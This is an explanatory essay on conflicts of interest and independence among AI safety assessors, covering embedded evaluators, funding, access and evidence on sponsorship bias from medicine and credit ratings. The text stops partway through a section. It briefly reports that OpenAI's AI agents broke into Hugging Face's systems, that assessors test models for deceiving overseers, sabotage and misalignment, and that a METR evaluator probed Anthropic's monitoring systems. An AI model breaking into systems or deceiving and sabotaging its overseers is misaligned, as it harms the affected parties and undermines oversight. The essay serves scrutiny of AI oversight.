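# Conflicts of interest in AI safety assessments: why independent academic panels are used and what independence can and cannot guarantee

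## What is a conflict of interest, and who assesses the safety of AI companies?

An AI safety assessment is a judgment of how much harm an AI company's systems could do and how well the company guards against it. Most assessments are of companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An assessment may be a letter grade on a public scorecard or months of work inside a company's offices. Investors, insurers, business customers and governments would like to rely on these assessments because much of what matters about a model's training and safeguards is confidential, and few outsiders could interpret it even if it were public.

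The people who assess the safety of AI companies usually have ties to them. Some work for the companies, while others take their money, need their permission to see anything, or have friends on the staff. One response has been to use independent panels of academics and other outside experts, who judge in a personal capacity and are not employed by the companies. Whether such a panel deserves more trust than other assessors depends on its conflicts of interest and its independence, two ideas that medicine and accounting worked out long before AI companies existed.

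### Conflict of interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as any situation in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. This is milder than the everyday meaning, which comes close to an accusation of corruption. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine set out the standard definition in 2009, drawing on earlier work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Rodwin points out in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the term had long had a clear meaning in law and public policy.

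The primary interest is what a professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a research result. For someone assessing an AI company, it is an accurate account of how safe the company's systems are. Secondary interests are other things a person might want from the work, such as income, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. Most of these are legitimate. An evaluator's wish for another contract, for example, becomes a problem only when it outweighs the evidence in their judgment.

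A conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so pointing one out does not allege misconduct. An evaluator may truthfully say that money would never affect her findings and still have a conflict. The committee had practical reasons for ignoring motives. Outsiders usually cannot establish them, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People may not know their own motives either, since research suggests that even small gifts can sway decisions without the recipient noticing.

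An assessor's interests matter because many of the people who depend on a professional judgment cannot check the work themselves, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. This is largely true of AI. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, cannot rerun a test of whether the underlying model deceives its overseers. Many findings are also close calls, and whether readers accept those depends heavily on how much they trust the assessor.

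Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The committee weighed how likely the secondary interest is to sway the judgment and how serious the harm would be if it did. The likelihood rises with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. The harm grows with the importance of the primary interest and the reach of the decision, and it shrinks when someone competent reviews the work. AI safety assessment does badly on several of these factors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty authors for outside audits of AI companies, describes the standards for such work as nascent, which leaves assessors a lot of discretion. In January 2026, the proposal was still calling for a body that could accredit auditors and hold them to account.

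### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors also face a conflict of interest, since the company whose accounts they check normally pays them. Their profession addresses this with a duty of independence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) understands independence as a state of mind, marked by objectivity and lack of bias. It acknowledges that nobody can see into an auditor's mind, so others must generally judge independence from what they can observe.

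Auditing rules therefore require independence both in fact and in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if nothing is compromising their judgment, and in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would find no good cause to doubt this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the standard for audits of public bodies, has long asked for both. GAO's *Amendment No. 3*, from 2002, required auditors to be free of impairments "both in fact and appearance", and GAO's *Independence*, a chapter of the later standard, keeps both requirements but calls the first "independence of mind".

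An evaluator's actual impartiality can differ from how impartial they appear. Someone who shares a flat with an employee of the company may judge it honestly but would still appear to have a conflict of interest. Another evaluator may privately hope for a job there, yet appear independent because they have no conflicts listed on their disclosure form.

IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international code of ethics for accountants, describes an audit firm that notices several large bank transfers at a manufacturer that is expanding abroad. If the firm's own advisory arm had consulted on the expansion, or if the manufacturer's chief executive threatened to fire the firm for spending extra time on the transfers, the code would most likely require a remedy, even without proof that the auditors had ignored the transfers.

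The National Academies committee on conflicts of interest in medicine objected to policies that list "perceived" conflicts alongside "actual" ones. It argued that this wording suggests a conflict becomes real only once somebody has misbehaved, and that it invites accusations based only on an uninformed person's suspicion. The auditors' test partly answers the second objection, because it imagines a reasonable and informed observer who considers the safeguards as well as the ties. In AI, though, real observers often lack the information they need. Brundage and colleagues write that when companies let outsiders see non-public material, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers who don't know who paid for an assessment, or who could remove material from it, cannot apply the test.

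AI companies and evaluators have begun to write their own criteria for independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, goes further. It says an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator should also keep editorial control over a report's conclusions and which parts of it are made public. The letter allows one limit on publication, a time-limited redaction process used only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

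### Interests other than money

Most of those specific tests concern money or corporate control, as conflict-of-interest rules usually do. The National Academies committee defended this focus on the grounds that money is easier to measure, so rules about it are easier to apply fairly. Money is also the main way companies influence professionals, since a drug company cannot award a prestigious scientific prize. The committee did not claim that money corrupts more than other things.

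According to the US Office of Research Integrity, non-financial conflicts, such as the wish for recognition, are found throughout academic research. The GAO standard lists two kinds that matter a good deal in AI. A familiarity threat comes from a close or long relationship with the people under audit, and a bias threat comes from the auditor's political, ideological, social or other convictions.

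Both personal ties and prior beliefs have raised questions about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The disclosure raises a question of appearance, but it does not show whether those staff assess those companies, and it is not evidence that any finding was too lenient. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a grave danger. Friendship with a company's staff would tend to make an assessor lenient, while a prior conviction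 that the technology is dangerous could make the same assessor harsh.

### The kinds of assessor

Every large AI company assesses its own safety. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the work people give them. These assessments are useful because a company's own staff know its systems best, but they are not enough. The company gains from a good result, which lets it release a model sooner and reassures customers. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. The company also holds most of the evidence, so readers of its report often cannot tell under what conditions it ran a test, or whether it softened or omitted a bad result. These problems can arise without dishonesty, because people in a close-knit team keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.

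Outsiders have found problems that insiders missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, METR reports, discovered several new vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that the developers then fixed. Those colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which stand to get more work if companies take up outside auditing. That is a conflict of interest by the committee's definition, though it does not make the paper's argument wrong.

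An invited outside evaluator tests a model with the company's agreement, often shortly before release. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). This timing is a weakness because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, some of the worst failures may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before there is a finished version to test.

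Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR such access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of its conclusions, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can require some redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside organisations for a similar but more limited scheme.

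Governments have testers too, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, convenes a panel of experts who grade companies largely from public information. The International AI Safety Report, produced by an international panel of roughly one hundred experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on AI risk for governments and does not grade companies.

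Influence can enter any of these arrangements through the choice of assessor, the payment, the access to evidence or the publication of the result.

| Kind of assessor, with an example | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-assessment (Anthropic's risk reports) | The company | The company | The company | The company |
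| Invited outside evaluator (METR on GPT-5.6 Sol) | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | METR's donors; companies have supplied free use of models | The company | The evaluator, within its agreement with the company |
| Embedded evaluator (Transluce at OpenAI) | The company, which also approves each person | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | The company | The evaluator, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
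| Government institute (UK AI Security Institute) | The government | Taxpayers | The company, usually by voluntary agreement | The institute, within its agreement with the company |
| Outside rating from public information (AI Safety Index) | The convener, which picks the panel | The convener, from donations | Nobody, beyond what companies publish or volunteer | The convener |
| International scientific panel (International AI Safety Report) | Governments and the chair | Governments | Nobody; the panel works from published research | The chair and the writers |

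The company appears in the access column in four of the six rows. That column deserves the most attention because a company can weaken an assessment by limiting access, without paying anyone or changing the report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models and a selection of internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and it states that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access.

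OpenAI also approves each member of the Transluce team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It is reasonable for a company to vet people before giving them access to its systems, but this also gives OpenAI a say in who counts as independent enough to assess it.

The payment column is the easiest to misread, because an evaluator that takes no fee can still have conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which removes one secondary interest, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. METR is funded by donations, so the question becomes what interests its donors have. Its policy is to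 reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request cuts of non-public information. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR has tried another way to reassure readers about what they cannot see. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, which is one reason its independence matters.

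The assessors in the last two rows avoid nearly all of these conflicts. AI companies don't choose the AI Safety Index panel or edit its grades, but they also don't have to give the panel access to their files. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that companies have access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. A panel of professors working from public documents can check whether a company has published a plan for shutting down a misbehaving model, but it cannot test the plan.

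## How can an AI company influence an outside assessor?

An AI company can influence an outside assessor simply by controlling something the assessor would like to have later, such as another contract, further access to the company's systems or a well-paid job. The company doesn't have to bribe anyone or ask for a particular result, and it may not even intend the effect. Influence can also come from people whose wealth depends on the company, such as employees who donate to the assessor.

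### Fees and repeat business

Some evaluators charge the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo therefore generally asks for market value. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome of its work, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

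Those rules cover the current contract and side payments. Future contracts are harder to regulate, because a company that dislikes a report can hire a different assessor next time without ever having written down that further work depended on a favorable report.

In an invented example, an evaluation firm has found a serious weakness in a company's safeguards. It can write a harsh report that leads with the weakness or a mild one that mentions it in passing. Future work for the company would bring the firm $1 million in profit, and the firm thinks it has a 90% chance of getting that work after a mild report but only 40% after a harsh one. Writing the harsh report would therefore reduce its expected profit from future work by $500,000, from $900,000 to $400,000.

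A mild report could cost the firm $2 million of other business if the weakness later causes an accident and people learn that the firm played it down. The firm puts the chance of this at 10%, so the expected cost is $200,000. The mild report is then worth $700,000, still $300,000 more than the harsh one.

In general, the mild report pays better whenever

(*p*<sub>mild</sub> − *p*<sub>harsh</sub>) × *V* > *q* × *L*

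where the two *p*'s are the chances of being rehired after each report, *V* is the value of the future work, *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss if exposure comes. Each change below, made on its own, reverses the choice.

| Invented case | Value of mild report | Value of harsh report | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $700,000 | $400,000 | Mild |
| Chance of exposure rises from 10% to 30% | $300,000 | $400,000 | Harsh |
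| Loss if exposed rises from $2 million to $6 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | Harsh |
| Chance of being rehired after a harsh report rises from 40% to 80% | $700,000 | $800,000 | Harsh |
| Future work is worth $300,000 instead of $1 million | $70,000 | $120,000 | Harsh |

The formula leaves out the fee for the current job because the firm keeps it whichever report it writes. A ban on outcome-based pay therefore doesn't remove the temptation to write the mild report. Confidentiality makes that temptation stronger. If it cut the chance of exposure to 5%, the advantage of the mild report would grow to $400,000.

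This calculation leaves out honesty, and many assessors would publish the harsh report even if it lost them money. Few would make the calculation at all. The financial incentive is more likely to affect small decisions about ambiguous evidence, such as whether to call a weakness "serious" or "notable".

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-documented case of a company paying for its own test involves a mathematics test, FrontierMath, rather than a safety assessment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath as a set of very hard problems. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email the problems or put them into online editors, in case they leaked.

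On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change. According to the post, many of the contributing mathematicians had not known who was paying, and most people had assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

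According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, then still in preparation, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

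The contract also barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI as its funder without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the launch of o3. Epoch had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them, without naming the company.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post, writing that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. He also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

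Other readers pointed out that a company could benefit from having the problems without training on them. It could test many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score, which rivals without the problems could not do. An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But according to The Decoder, he told readers that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

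OpenAI's money affected what the public knew, and when. Epoch AI had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's role, so readers could not take it into account for the first weeks after the benchmark's release. Nothing in this record suggests that the money changed a problem or a score. By the time Epoch published its clarification, OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems. Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and would disclose both publicly.

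### Choosing the assessor

A company can get a favourable assessment from honest assessors by choosing which ones to hire. Assessors differ in how strict they are, which methods they use and what they look for, so a company that knows their habits can hire the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from choosing auditors this way.

The company can also choose the question. Developers have a large say in the scope and timing of any assessment that uses non-public information. A company worried about how its chatbot treats distressed users could invite experts on biological weapons, whose report could be accurate but would not address that worry. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software.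 Booz Allen sells evaluations, so he has an interest in criticizing those of others.

Both companies that have embedded evaluators chose the evaluators themselves. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and in October 2026 it was in early talks with others, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI chose four organisations. Neither company appears to have sought lenient evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, criticised the limited access but considered the four organisations credible. However, an outsider cannot tell whether a company chose its evaluators only for their expertise or also for their tact.

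### Invitations and future access

Access can influence an evaluator that charges nothing in the same way that future fees do in the example above. METR needs inside access to AI companies to do its work, and the companies decide whether to grant it. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR has over it. If METR's staff expect to need access again, they have a reason to keep the companies happy.

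The terms can also give a company more direct power. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact anything in the review. Anthropic used neither right. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. One of them was that Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

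That is some evidence against the suspicion that METR is lenient with its hosts, but it is limited because nobody knows what METR would have written if its future access had not been at stake.

When that review appeared, METR was already studying, at Anthropic's invitation, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most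 informative.

It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred, so an assessor who wanted to please the company would have had to work out which one to favour. Rapid acceleration was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, but it could also have impressed investors shortly before the share sale.

### Free computing credits

Testing a frontier model can take a lot of computing. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and they often give evaluators free tokens. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but says it uses "significant free tokens" from them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied access and tokens as METR's partners in trial risk assessments.

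There is good reason to give evaluators free tokens. If they had to pay full price, a company could discourage scrutiny by charging a lot, and every test would send donors' money to the company being tested. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, and tokens used that way are closer to a donation. If a company withdrew them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less research. Having several suppliers helps, since no single company could cut off the whole supply.

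Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* also allows it to accept credits that reduce the cost of evaluating a developer's system or doing related research. Transluce promises to disclose these credits in any publication for which it used them.

### Shares and jobs

An assessor who owns shares in a company gains if a good report raises the share price. Evaluation staff who used to work at an AI company may still hold stock they received as part of their pay. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Transluce does the same where the interest is significant, and counts shares held through a spouse or dependent. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

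An AI company can also own part of an assessor, including one that assesses a competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic has kept its stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from a report that damaged OpenAI. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

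The prospect of a job is a more personal incentive, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a company knows that their future boss may read the report. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's disclosures, one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time. The disclosure lets readers discount that person's contribution if they can tell which part it was. Bak-Coleman has used the case to criticise the evaluators' written standard on independence, which covers current employment but not job offers.

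People also move from AI companies to assessors. Bak-Coleman lists a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. Another had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce study of one of its models. Former staff may be fond of their old colleagues or may have left in disgust. They also know where a company's weak points are likely to be, which an assessor without that history could take months to learn.

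Family ties can influence an assessor just as a job can. METR investigated after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. That timing reduces the concern, but it doesn't rule out that the investigator or Christiano expected the appointment.

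### Donations from people made rich by AI companies

Most evaluators that refuse company money depend on donations, and AI has made many potential donors rich. Transluce, which publishes unusually precise figures, reports that 6% of its revenue in the fiscal year ending 31 December 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were unrestricted donations, which Transluce could spend as it saw fit. It received nothing from the AI companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had never carried out a paid evaluation.

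Employees of two companies that Transluce might assess supplied 38% of its revenue. The policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. The 38% would therefore exclude donations from a founder who had left a developer or an investor who had never worked for one, however much of their wealth was in AI shares.

Employees are separate from the company, and some give to evaluators because their work has made them worried about AI. Their donations could still influence an evaluator, because their wealth rises and falls with their employer's value and they can choose not to give again next year. An evaluator that lost a third of its income would probably have to lay off staff, and it would know this even if no donor complained.

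The figures also complicate Transluce's current work inside OpenAI, because employees of OpenAI's main rival gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's own employees did. Someone at OpenAI could suspect Transluce of being too harsh on the company, while members of the public could suspect it of being too lenient.

METR has a stricter policy and does not accept donations from frontier AI company employees or donations made at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, as well as foundations and pooled funds that combine money from many donors. The policy removes the most direct tie but does not exclude donors who have invested in AI companies without working for them.

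### Bak-Coleman's map of the ties

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 28 November 2026) includes an interactive map of the connections among AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. A simpler second map adds the billionaires who fund many of them.

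Bak-Coleman sees a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, those charities set up organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all of these. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy and co-founded a forecasting institute with money from the same circle of funders. Another example is a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

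Bak-Coleman judges the result by METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many people would. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of the AI companies, with inspectors paid by a charity that oil investors fund. He criticizes the structure and does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He says that his map is far from exhaustive and that he made it with extensive help from AI, and he invites corrections. He also names an exception, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which belongs to the forum but not to this circle.

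One of the two main defences of the evaluators is that few people outside the circle have the necessary skills. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a reasonable defence of hiring former lab employees, but it explains the funding less well, because a donor needs no technical skill and a foundation with no AI investments could pay for the same work.

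A second safeguard is that donors do not control the findings. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits, and the AI Evaluator Forum also insists that evaluators keep editorial control. These rules stop a funder from rewriting a report, but an evaluator can still guess what a funder would like, and a funder can still give next year's money to someone else.

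Bak-Coleman's map reveals a lot about how closely these organisations are connected, but it contains no example of an evaluator softening, dropping or inventing a finding because of a tie. A list of funders and former employers can't show whether those ties influenced any findings. Testing that would require comparing what tied and untied assessors conclude about the same systems. AI has too few untied assessors to make this easy, but researchers have been making such comparisons in medicine for decades.

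## How much do financial interests change experts' findings?

Studies in medicine, finance and forensic psychology have found that experts' conclusions tend to favor whoever pays them. The effect is often moderate and tends to be larger where the work leaves more room for judgment. None of the best studies involved AI safety, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI safety assessors.

### Drug trials

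The effect of financial interests on findings is easiest to study in medicine, because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, a researcher typically gathers the trials of one class of drug, separates the industry-funded ones from the rest and compares the two groups' outcomes. Researchers have published hundreds of such studies since the mid-1990s.

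In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with independently funded ones. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (a risk ratio of 1.27). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

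| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio, industry-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

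The interval for harms runs from well below 1 to well above it, so those four papers can't show whether sponsorship makes a difference there. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as very low for harms, low for conclusions and moderate for efficacy.

The last row suggests that some of the bias arises when authors interpret their results, because conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

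Sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment). A reader who checked only the methods would therefore miss the tendency to favor sponsors. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

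The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may mostly fund trials of products they already have good reason to believe in, while universities test more products that are unlikely to work. Company-funded trials would then have better results even if everyone were impartial.

The size of the gap also varies a lot. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials that had at least some industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which could be mistaken for a near-tripling of the share of favourable results. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they rise steeply as the share of favourable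 results nears 100%.

The gap is wider in research on drinks. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, while seven of the other 19 did.

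### How accurate data can mislead

A sponsor can get a favourable result without anyone falsifying data. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for openness in medical research, reports that the Cochrane reviewers pointed to how sponsors frame the question and to selective reporting of favourable results.

Suppose a company has a new drug that lowers blood pressure by 8 points. In this hypothetical example, the standard drug lowers it by 10 points at the usual dose and 5 at half the dose, and a placebo lowers it by 2. The company could run a flawless trial against either the placebo or the half dose and truthfully report that its drug worked better. But a doctor choosing between the two drugs needs a trial against the usual dose, which would show that the new drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points less.

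AI developers make similar choices when they compare a new model with older ones or with rivals. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an analysis of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found that in 22 of the reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. When two models are tested under different conditions, their scores may differ because of the conditions rather than the models. Developers reran every comparison model under one set-up for only eight reports, and only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. These findings show that developers had ample room to pick comparisons that flattered their models, but not that they did so.

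Industry can also influence which questions researchers ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. About half had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment. Those ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

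That pattern would suit a company that would rather see users blamed for a problem than its product. The company need not pressure researchers. It can support people whose interests already suit it, and their work then makes up more of the published record. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the money redirected anyone's attention. Scientists who want to study sharing may also need the companies' data more.

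In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that they knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier AI company's safety culture. They also found that outsiders with access to non-public information mostly tested models for dangerous capabilities. Companies might well prefer questions about their models to questions about their management, but models are also easier to test, so the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

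### Credit ratings before and after the payer changed

The bond market once offered a clean comparison of the same product when different parties paid for it, which drug research rarely does. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

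Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. An improving economy should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

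Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings cut issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

The rise occurred only among bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is strong evidence that the fees mattered, because most other explanations would predict a rise among all bonds.

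The study covers only one change in one agency's fees, half a century ago. It also cannot show that S&P's earlier ratings were correct, because issuers were paying Moody's, its benchmark, throughout. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary experimental evidence that ratings can also lean towards what investors want when investors pay for them.

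Bond ratings can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repays. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how generous each agency tends to be towards each firm, and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that favour the issuer. Bonds with inflated ratings were later more likely to be downgraded and to default. Shopping for favourable ratings was most pronounced among complex bonds, which are harder to rate.

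### Experiments with hired experts

In American courts, experts for the prosecution tend to rate sex offenders as more dangerous than experts for the defence do, even when both use the same scoring instrument on the same person. This might be only because lawyers hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, argue that only a true experiment can separate the effect of this selection from the effect of being hired.

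*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers gave them free training on two instruments and, some weeks later, paid them to score what they believed were files from a large legal case. Each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a random half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. All the experts scored the same offenders. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that only four guessed that the case was fake.

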